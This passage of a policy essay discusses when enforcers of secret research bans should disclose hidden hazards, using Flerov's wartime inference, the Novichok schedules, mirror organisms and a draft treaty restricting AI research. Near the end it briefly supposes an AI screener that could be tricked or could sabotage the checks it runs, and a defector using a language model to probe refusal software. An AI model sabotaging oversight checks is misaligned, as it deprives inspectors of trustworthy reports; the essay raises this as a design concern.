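An enforcer's founders can make its members less likely to share the same outlook. They can choose some members from fields that the bans restrict, limit how long anyone serves, and have someone outside the enforcer control appointments and clearances. They can also pay one person to argue against every entry, as a special advocate would, so that members hear the other side even when no scientist has complained. Rules on conflicts of interest, like those for the new American board, help less, because someone with no financial or personal stake can still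 have spent twenty years among people with the same worries.

The panel could also publish how many entries it kept unanimously and how many it kept by a single vote, so that the public can see whether its members ever disagree. Constant agreement would be only a hint of lax review, because the list might be excellent.

A direct test would be more informative. Each year, outside scientists could write ten plausible but false entries banning harmless work and mix them with the 60 real ones before the panel reviews the list. The enforcer would never act on the false entries. Members who struck out eight of the ten would deserve more trust than members who struck out two, and publishing the score would reveal nothing about the real hazards. The test would show only whether members can recognise a weak case for a ban, not whether they would remove one that the enforcer badly wanted to keep.

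## Deciding when to name a hazard that was kept quiet

A review panel can renew a secret entry every year, but it can't stop other people from discovering the hazard. The enforcer may also have less time than it expects to decide whether to name it publicly, because specialists can sometimes tell that somebody is keeping quiet.

### Georgy Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. That same year, American physicists agreed to stop publishing papers on nuclear fission, as Leo Szilard had been urging since 1939.

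Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded in 1941, and Flerov went to an air force academy to train as an engineer. He kept pressing for the work to resume. Then he noticed that American journals had no new papers on nuclear physics. He rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls recounted in a 1995 New York Review of Books article on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme.

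Accounts differ on how much the letter mattered. In *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2011) says that the missing papers were arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision and that Stalin took the point very seriously. But according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Peierls wasn't sure that the letter alone would have made a difference.

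Stalin's government had better evidence than Flerov did. In October 1941 a spy had passed Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, according to *David Holloway's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Officials did nothing with it at first, because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work, and made the bomb an urgent priority only after Hiroshima. So although Flerov drew a correct inference from the missing papers, they probably did little to speed up the Soviet bomb.

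Flerov was also unusually well prepared to notice the silence, because he had helped write a plan for uranium research in 1940 and knew which papers should have been appearing. Some of the silence concerned his own 1940 discovery. A blog by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that the lack of any American response to it helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. This recollection is second-hand but plausible, because physicists would normally have rushed to follow up such a result.

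Bellovin thinks the Americans may have concealed important details but gave away "the high-order bit" (the digit that counts most in a binary number), which was that fission was promising enough to pursue in the middle of a war. The details stayed hidden longer. According to Holloway, Soviet scientists learned of one important property of plutonium only when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, told them about it.

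The silence was conspicuous because fission had been such a busy subject. If papers in a field appear at random, averaging three a month, the chance of a three-month gap is e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. If the field averages one paper a year, the chance is 78%, and nobody would find the gap suspicious. Readers also have to rule out innocent explanations. Flerov could have supposed that American physicists had left for other war work, as most Soviet ones had.

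An enforcer that secretly bans a busy line of research should therefore expect specialists to notice within months. It can delay this by letting scientists in the field publish harmless results, or avoid it by acting before the first papers appear. Withdrawing published papers is worse than stopping new ones. Someone like Flerov can infer from a missing paper only that something in the field is sensitive, but a withdrawn paper's title and authors usually remain in indexes, and anyone with an old copy can see exactly what the censor removed. If the enforcer has to stop a whole field that is already publishing, it might as well announce a broad public rule, since the people best able to misuse the field will work out that it is sensitive anyway.

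### Twenty-three years off the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans the use of any chemical to harm people or animals through its toxicity. It also has three published lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 is the strictest and covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons.

When states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, Western governments already knew that the Soviet Union had developed a new group of nerve agents, the Novichoks, but didn't try to have the agents listed. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments were afraid of exposing their intelligence sources and of advertising a new kind of weapon to other countries.

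The general ban still covered Novichoks, so a chemist who made one as a weapon couldn't claim that nobody had warned him. Leaving them off the schedules undermined fair notice far less than a secret research ban would. The harm fell on those who had to detect the agents or treat the victims.

The governments' silence was less useful, but still had some value, after a former Soviet weapons chemist published what he said were the structures, about ten years before anyone used a Novichok in England. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that published accounts contradicted one another about what the chemicals were. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, considered the subject in 2011 and could not verify any of the accounts. A government that proposed the correct structures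 for Schedule 1 would have told everyone which account to believe, much as the American government vouched for Howard Morland's article by suing *The Progressive*.

On 4 March 2018, somebody in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and his daughter. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. At the end of June, Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley, who lived nearby, found a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok. Sturgess sprayed her wrists from it, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later.

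After the Salisbury attack, the OPCW asked its advisers what was known about Novichok agents. They found no verifiable data on how toxic the agents were, how to detect them, how to treat victims or what equipment would protect rescuers. The advisers urged states to share what they knew in ways that would limit the risk of proliferation. According to Kelle, only Russia publicly acknowledged responding to the OPCW's request for information. It sent scientific papers and patents that it had been citing to suggest that Western countries might have invented the agents.

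Other governments may have answered privately, and Britain, at least, already knew a good deal. It named the type of agent eight days after the Salisbury attack, which suggests that its laboratories knew what to look for. Laboratories working for the OPCW later confirmed the chemical's identity. Britain could have told the OPCW's inspectors what to look for years earlier, in confidence, without putting anything on a public list. This probably would not have saved Sturgess, because nobody knew the bottle was there. But the worst harm from the silence came from keeping the details from defenders as well as the public.

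The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal the next month. States approved both in November 2019, after Russia dropped a disputed part of its proposal. These were the first changes to the schedules, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Inspectors therefore waited 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning for rules requiring states to declare facilities that make these agents and open them to inspection.

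The delay also gave states time to dismantle such facilities, and the amendment does not require a state to declare one it has already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists had first developed Novichoks. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if the buildings were demolished by June 2020, Russia would never have to declare them.

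Doctors got help sooner than inspectors did. British health officials issued a briefing for emergency departments in July 2018, and American officials published guidance the following January; neither had to wait for the amendment. Scientists have since published research on detection and decontamination, and the OPCW has added measurements of the new agents to the database its laboratories use to identify samples.

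States also found a way to list the agents without identifying them too precisely. Two of the new entries describe families so broad that an estimated 300 billion chemical structures would fit. These entries cover many variants that nobody has made yet, and they help a would-be poisoner less than a short list would. But they still left gaps, and when somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, OPCW tests found a related agent that wasn't on any schedule.

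Nobody knows how many states or groups would have tried to make Novichoks if the treaty had named them in 1993, so nobody can show that the silence was a mistake from the beginning. The silence is much harder to defend after about 2008, when the supposed structures were in print. Even if governments were still right not to confirm the structures publicly, they had less and less reason to leave inspectors and hospitals unable to recognise the agents.

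### Naming mirror organisms before they exist

Many of the molecules in living things, including proteins and DNA, could also exist in a mirror-image form, as a left glove mirrors a right one. A mirror organism would be made entirely of such molecules. In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and colleagues warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They thought nobody would be able to build one for at least ten years. They recommended that scientists not create mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders not support work aimed at creating them.

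Adamala and colleagues publicised a danger that might never exist if people listened, whereas governments had kept quiet about a weapon that already existed. Adamala had herself been interested in building mirror cells, and without a public warning, other scientists could have gone on trying in good faith. Enforcing a secret ban would have meant finding each of them. The ban would also have shut down a subject that scientists had discussed openly for years, and their colleagues would have wondered why.

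The group released a long technical report along with the article, rather than a short statement that kept its reasons private. A hostile reader can learn more from such a report than from a bare warning. But the group was asking biologists to give up a line of research, and many would have dismissed a bare warning about an imaginary organism. The members said they had been sceptical themselves at first, and they wanted other scientists to check their conclusions. The openness was acceptable because a reader in 2024 could not act on the idea. If the capability had been a year away instead of ten, the same report would have been much more dangerous.

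Some other scientists objected that the danger was distant and speculative, and worried about how far a ban might extend. Chemists study mirror-image molecules partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them useful as drugs. Adamala and colleagues did not want to stop that work. But chemists who make larger mirror molecules may be developing tools that others could use to build a mirror cell, so scientists still have to agree on where the forbidden work begins. They can at least debate this in public because the hazard has been named.

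The American funding ban of July 2026 includes the creation of mirror organisms in a footnote. Wain-Hobson calls this inclusion "excellent" and in line with what many signatories of the *Science* article had in mind. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever pays for it, would require further legislation. For now, universities with federal life sciences funding must report such work to their main funding agency every year, even if the work is funded from elsewhere.

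Wain-Hobson also complains that people have seriously discussed mirror life, whose risks lie in the future, but have said little about risky experiments on existing microbes. He thinks those experiments have been a danger for 20 years. Mirror life may have been easier to discuss partly because hardly anyone's job depended on building a mirror cell. A warning is easier to accept before laboratories, grants and careers depend on the research.

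It is too soon to call the decision a success. No one can build a mirror organism yet, so the lack of misuse so far doesn't show that the decision was right. The real test will come if the technology arrives and someone who first read about the danger in *Science* wants to misuse it.

### When to end the silence

Four kinds of event should make an enforcer reconsider keeping an entry secret: somebody else discovers the hazard, the secret leaks, somebody misuses the knowledge, or a defence becomes available. The hazard of mirror organisms was named before any of these had happened, so nobody has to wait for one of them before naming a hazard.

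Independent discovery is often quicker than the people keeping a secret expect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Without espionage, it could still have done so by 1951 or 1952, according to the best estimates cited in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Perfect secrecy at Los Alamos would therefore have gained the United States only about two or three years. Soviet physicists already knew the subject well and read the same papers as everyone else. Peierls had wondered whether to publish a calculation about chain reactions, but he did, and two Soviet physicists based their own calculations on it. So did the British work that led to the report that reached Moscow.

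An enforcer with a pre-clearance desk can watch for independent discovery by counting the requests to do something it has secretly banned. One request in ten years might be a fluke, but if three unconnected laboratories each send one in the same year, people who would never ask permission have probably had the idea too.

A leak matters more if readers have good reason to believe it. The enforcer shouldn't rush to confirm a vague rumour, or one of five contradictory accounts, but in the meantime it can prepare the people who would have to respond. Whether to name the hazard may depend on how many of them there are. When the American advisory board wanted to limit the details of the bird flu experiments to those who needed them, Ron Fouchier said in an interview quoted by Bellovin that the list came to more than 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts. He thought information shared with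 more than ten people would soon be "on the street".

Fouchier wanted to publish, so he had a reason to exaggerate, but in the earlier example about private notices, 160 readers made a leak 80% likely. An enforcer that needs to brief a thousand defenders should assume the hazard will become public and prepare its own announcement before somebody else makes one.

Once someone has misused a hazard, most of the reason for hiding its existence is gone, because at least one attacker already knows about it. The enforcer should then immediately tell the public how to recognise the danger and what to do, but it can still withhold the method, which other attackers may not have. A serious accident in an honest laboratory calls for much the same response, since other laboratories may be about to repeat it.

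A defence makes naming a hazard safer only when people can use it. A vaccine that one government keeps in a freezer doesn't protect anyone abroad. The enforcer should also check that the defence works against obvious variants of the hazard, as the Navalny case suggests.

Here is a rough way to combine these considerations, with invented figures. Suppose that naming a hazard does 10 units of harm if no attacker knows about it yet, and none if one does. If an attacker does know, naming it prevents 5 units of harm, because hospitals can prepare. Either way, it relieves researchers and the public of burdens worth 1 unit. If *p* is the probability that an attacker already knows, naming does more good than harm when

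$$5p + 1 > 10(1 - p),$$

which means that *p* is above 60%. If there is a 10% chance each year that an attacker discovers the hazard, *p* passes 60% in the ninth year. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper and the annual chance is 20%, it does so in the fifth.

A vaccine that reduced the harm from attacks by 80% would change the condition to *p* + 1 > 2(1 − *p*). The enforcer could then name the hazard once *p* exceeded one third, which at 10% a year happens in the fourth year. Nobody will know the real figures, but the enforcer can write down its guesses when it adds the entry. A review panel can then check each year which guesses have changed, rather than whether the hazard still sounds frightening.

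### Why not publish after 90 days?

Computer security specialists have a more settled practice, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and sets a date for making the flaw public. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has normally given makers 90 days, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the maker issues a patch within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it.

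The deadline exists because makers may otherwise do nothing. Bellovin writes that too many companies deny reports of flaws, question the finder's competence or call in lawyers, and that companies fix many flaws only because somebody has published them or threatens to.

He learned this partly from his own mistake. About 20 years before he wrote, he had devised an attack on the system that translates website names into network addresses. He decided not to publish it and told only trusted colleagues and an emergency response centre. The attack eventually appeared on the internet anyway. He never found out whether somebody had leaked it, stolen it or thought of it independently. He then published his paper and concluded that the delay had mainly held back countermeasures.

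Bellovin sees a similar lesson in cryptography. In the 1960s and 1970s the US National Security Agency tried to suppress civilian research on codes, and a study group later recommended that authors voluntarily show the agency their papers before publication. These efforts did not slow the research. Bellovin thinks the country gained from the failure, since civilian cryptography now prevents crimes such as mobile phone cloning, which was common among drug dealers in the 1990s.

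These examples are good evidence that silence can harm defenders, but they come from a field where defenders can act quickly. A software company can often write a patch in weeks and send it to millions of machines overnight. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval in Britain and the United States, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. A biological enforcer that published a hazard after 90 days would usually do so before anyone could defend against it.

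Another difference is that a software deadline puts pressure on a company that made the flaw and can fix it, whereas no company is responsible for people's vulnerability to a pathogen. If an enforcer threatened to publish a biological hazard unless somebody produced a vaccine, the threat would fall on patients, who can't produce one. A software flaw also loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the patch, but a pathogen remains dangerous to anyone who hasn't been vaccinated.

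An enforcer can still use a fixed deadline, but for preparing a defence instead of publishing the hazard. A rule could require it to tell the review panel, within 90 days of making a secret entry, who might build a defence, whether it has briefed them and who is paying for the work. If nobody is working on a defence after two years, the panel should make the enforcer brief more people, because no one is using the time that secrecy provides. Under such a rule, Western governments that knew about Novichoks when the chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997 would have had to explain by 1999 why the treaty's inspectors still couldn't test for them.

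## A worked case: banning directions in AI research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty detailed enough to illustrate each decision an enforcer would have to make. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to make it safe. They fear that it would otherwise wipe out humanity. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and the authors concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

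### What the draft would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The coalition would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

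These limits would not work for long if researchers kept improving their methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would be monitoring, could then train such a system in about a week, instead of the two years it would take them now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

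Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

1. better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computing it needs
2. ways of spreading training over many sites so that it escapes monitoring, or of getting round the computing limits
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

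A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled work and let the division review it. They would have to stop prohibited work, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The division would also tell researchers who ask where the boundaries lie, and could move them, including at a researcher's request.

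Article IX requires each state to have an agency that carries this out within its borders. The agency would get to know researchers working close to the restricted areas, explain the categories to them and punish violations. It would also set up a secure way to report and contain prohibited discoveries that people make by accident.

### Nobody has decided whether the rulings are public

The four categories are the draft's public rule. The division would rule on whether a particular method falls under them, and whether it is controlled or prohibited. Nothing in Articles III, VIII or IX requires the division to publish these rulings or to keep them secret. The closest thing to a duty of notice is the agency's duty to explain the categories to researchers whose work is close to them.

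Other parts of the proposal do address publicity. A state that uses force or sabotage to stop a forbidden AI project must publicly identify its targets as soon as security permits. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the coalition keeps details of its tests on new AI models secret by default, and its technical head may release them only to reduce the chance of human extinction.

The omission matters because the same treaty could produce very different lists. If the division published every ruling, researchers would have fair notice, but a defector would get an official list of banned research to pursue. If it told only the people who asked, a careful researcher could still find out what to avoid, but the public couldn't tell whether the bans were sensible.

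Emergency rulings would be especially awkward to publish. Under Article III, the technical head can change the boundary of restricted research at once if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. If the technical head publishes an emergency ban naming a new training method and one country vetoes it, the method becomes legal again just after everyone has learned that the treaty's own experts thought it urgent to stop. It would be safer to privately notify the few companies able to use the method, and publish the ruling only if the Council approves it. The agency should then not punish work done during those thirty days by anyone who wasn't notified.

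### Would a ban tell a defector what works?

Publishing the four categories would reveal almost nothing, because AI companies are already interested in cheaper training and faster chips. By contrast, al-Zawahiri wrote that his enemies had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons.

Most defectors in AI would also mean no harm. They would want the same results that law-abiding researchers pursued before the ban, and if the argument about superintelligence is right, an honest laboratory that built it by mistake would cause the same disaster as a malicious one. In the earlier break-even example, the case for publication became much weaker when an attack was ten times as bad as an accident. Here the two could be equally bad, which strengthens the case for warning honest researchers clearly.

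Specific rulings are a harder question. Sceptics of secrecy can point out that AI researchers have already put a great many methods online, often with working code. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant know-how is spread across the private sector. They also count 50 to 100 models that companies had trained above the proposed limit by mid-2025, and expect that anyone will be able to download many of them.

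But reading all the papers doesn't show which methods matter. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a follow-up on how to detect banned work, notes that many ideas do well in small experiments and badly in large ones. Finding out which ones work at scale takes a lot of computing power, and a defector hiding from inspectors has very little. If an official ruling called a method too dangerous to study, he could skip the test, because the ruling would suggest that the method works.

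A published ban could save a defector a lot of time. Suppose 100 published methods look good in small experiments, but only five would work at full scale. A defector who tests them in random order needs about 17 large tests on average to find one that works. If the division publicly bans 20 of them, including four of the five, he can test those first and needs only about four tests. If each test occupies his hidden cluster for a month, the ban saves him about a year. If the division instead bans 80 of the 100, including all five, he still needs between 13 and 14 tests. He learns much less from the broader ban, but it also blocks work on 75 methods that would never have worked at full scale.

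The example assumes that the division knows more than the defector does. At first it might, because AI companies have run large experiments that they never published, and inspectors would see their records. Once the treaty had stopped the largest training runs, officials would have to judge new methods without such evidence. A list based on guesses would help a defector much less, but he might not know that the officials were guessing.

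How much a public ruling gives away therefore depends on what people already know about the method.

| State of the method | What a public ruling adds | How to give notice |
|---|---|---|
| In wide use | Almost nothing | Name it publicly |
| Published, but never tested at full scale | That officials expect it to work | Cover it with a broad category |
| Known only inside one company | That it exists and probably works | Tell that company privately |

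In 2017, the transformer would have belonged in the middle row. Its inventors at Google presented it mainly as a way to translate languages, and few readers could have known how much it would change AI. A public ban that year would have been a strong hint that it was important.

### Listing what is allowed

The draft also contains an AI Technique Whitelist, which could make many specific bans unnecessary. Under Article IV, training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on this list. An inspector can check a company's code against this list without knowing which other methods are dangerous, or why. A refusal doesn't show that a method works, because the coalition refuses every method it hasn't approved.

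Honest developers would know in advance what they may use, so the list would give them fair notice. It would also make secret discoveries less useful. Scher expects that someone who found a new method on a small hidden cluster would want to use it on the largest clusters, which inspectors would be watching.

But if the coalition approved 990 of 1,000 known methods, the missing ten would stand out, like the one dye missing from a list of safe dyes. It could avoid this by approving only the methods needed for permitted projects, which would leave most harmless methods off the list too. Developers would lose some useful techniques, although below 10²² operations they could still use any that Article VIII didn't prohibit.

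The approved list can't replace Article VIII, because much AI research takes very little computing. Scher cites work by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity than eight H100s. The draft leaves clusters up to twice that size unmonitored, so a researcher could make a similar discovery on one of them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

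This makes AI harder to police than most dangerous biology. A laboratory working on a pathogen must obtain the organism or order its DNA, and keep its staff from catching it. An AI researcher can test an idea on rented chips and send the result abroad in a short message. But biologists may need to know about a hazard because it could arise in nature, and hospitals can prepare for a disease once they know about it. Neither reason for openness applies to a training method, so someone enforcing a ban on AI research gives up less by keeping a specific ruling secret.

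### Earlier attempts to keep AI research private

In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. Its leaders worried that some of their insights might speed up dangerous AI, and they wanted their researchers to think freely without first asking whether each idea was safe to share. Two years later MIRI announced that this research had largely failed. It later shifted its main effort to policy and public communication.

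Conjecture, a London start-up, published a similar policy in 2022. It classed each project as secret, private or public, and only selected people could know about the secret ones. In 2023 it announced a new main research programme but withheld most of the technical details because its competitors were racing to build more powerful systems.

Outsiders cannot tell whether either policy prevented any harm. MIRI's research didn't work, so its secrets may have had little value to anyone else, but outside critics might have noticed the problems sooner if they had seen it. Both organisations were small, and their staff knew about the organisations' concerns when they joined. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of whether a treaty body could silence thousands of people who disagreed with the ban.

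### How long a method could stay secret

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate is for overall progress, and the company might take longer to find one unusual method. But Scher warns that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, and that companies probably can't keep well-resourced states from stealing them.

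A ban would slow rediscovery by reducing the number of people looking. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If halving the effort doubles the time needed, a method that others would have found in six months would stay hidden for between five and fifty years. This is probably too optimistic, because those who carried on would include the most determined researchers, some of them backed by a government.

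AI systems could undo much of this delay. In June 2026 Scher wrote that leading companies were working to automate their researchers' jobs, and that humans were still important to the work but would probably become much less so within several years. He thinks AI systems might be doing a substantial share of AI research, or even all of it, by the time a treaty took effect. A defector would then need only computing power and a copy of a capable system, instead of rare human experts. If such copies increased the hidden effort twentyfold, the five years would shrink to three months, and the fifty years to two and a half years.

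Whether they could do so depends on what limits AI research. Copies of an AI system would help enormously if the main limit is a shortage of good ideas and people to write the code, but if it is a shortage of chips for experiments, the copies would spend most of their time waiting for the same small cluster. Scher reports that specialists disagree about this and that nobody has settled it publicly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

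An enforcer that wants to keep training methods secret for years would therefore also have to restrict AI systems that can do research. Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a new model's training data and testing whether the model can do AI research. He admits that testers cannot yet establish a firm upper limit on what a model can do. Such rules also would not affect models that people had already downloaded.

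The enforcer could also watch for signs that a secret had spread. The draft lets the coalition test models that developers have trained within the limits. If several unconnected developers produced models much better than their computing power could explain, a hidden method might be circulating. Scher cautions that such tests can only show that an investigation is needed, because researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities well from what went into it. If the investigation confirmed that the method had spread, the enforcer would have little reason to keep its name from honest researchers.

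### Who would need to know

Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Private notice could work for the few hundred, but not for everyone who might discover a method by accident. If each reader had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a notice, sending it to 5,000 people would give a 39% chance of at least one leak. With 70,000 readers, a leak would be almost certain. The enforcer should therefore give most researchers the public categories and the approved list, and reserve details for people who already know the method or are close to finding it.

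The draft would spread accidental discoveries further than it needs to. A researcher who reports one tells her national agency, which must share the report with the Research Controls division. If the treaty had 191 members, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, and every state's representative read the report, a 1% chance of a leak from each would mean an 85% chance of at least one leak. Many of these readers would work for governments that might want to use the discovery. Article X also requires the coalition's technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, the two countries best able to exploit a better training method.

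The authors' reason for this is that neither power would trust a treaty body that could hide things from it, and each would want to know if a laboratory elsewhere had found a shortcut. But both could get much of that assurance from a cryptographic fingerprint of the report. A few cleared specialists, including some from each country, could then read the report itself.

The researcher also needs to know that reporting is safe. The draft protects whistleblowers who expose violations, but Article IX does not give immunity to someone who reports her own accidental discovery. Without immunity, she might delete her files and say nothing, and the enforcer would never learn that the discovery was within reach.

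### Answering researchers' questions

The division's duty to answer questions is a form of pre-clearance, but the draft contains no limit on questions, no deadline for answers and no rule on whether they are binding. If a tenth of the people who attend the top conferences each asked one question a year, the division would get 7,000, or about 27 every working day.

Scher suggests that organisations likely to do restricted research should register their plans in advance, and that software could do the first review to save time. He thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make it harder for violators to claim they didn't know the rules. But reviewers would often have to guess, because it is hard to predict what research will lead to.

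Fast automatic answers would make the list easy to discover. A defector could have a language model write hundreds of slightly different plans and see which the software refused. The division would need the same limits on questions as any other pre-clearance desk. It could also refuse plans for being new and unapproved, without indicating which it considered promising.

AI systems might also do part of the enforcement. Scher proposes having one screen all the code at high-risk organisations and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation, so that companies could keep their trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the right review took place every time, that nobody could trick the AI system, and that it was not itself sabotaging the checks. If the system worked from a list of dangerous methods, anyone who broke into it might also extract the list. A system that only compared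 code with known, approved methods would contain much less for an intruder to steal.

Even a correct answer might not protect the person who asked. The international division would interpret the ban, but each country's agency would impose the penalties, and the draft does not require the agency to accept the division's answers. Similarly, the FSB was free to ignore the clearance that Russian institutes gave their hypersonics researchers. An added clause could bar states from punishing people for work that the division had approved.

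### Who would check the division

The division would answer to the coalition's technical head, whom the Executive Council appoints and can dismiss. The Council can also veto the technical body's decisions. American and Chinese officials would watch each other closely for hidden projects, so this arrangement might be good at revealing that one side was ignoring a ban. It would be much worse at revealing that a ban was too broad, because neither government loses much when both stop the same harmless research.

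Researchers would have few ways to object. They could ask the division to change a category, but only states could start the treaty's dispute procedure. A university in Brazil that thought a ruling was mistaken would have to persuade its government to complain, and the Executive Council could then reject the complaint. The Council must hold a review conference every three years, but the rules on research could change many times between conferences.

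Scher and colleagues recognise that governments could misuse the power to track researchers, and suggest narrow legal authority, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. They argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously. Even if they are right, their argument is a reason to accept some enforcer, but it doesn't justify exempting that enforcer from independent review. Scher warns separately that officials could use some of his detection methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

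The draft could provide for review without requiring sensitive rulings to be published. It would need an independent panel like the one already described, with some members from outside the two leading powers and the authority to hear complaints directly from researchers. The authors left many details for later annexes, so they could add such a panel without changing the four categories.
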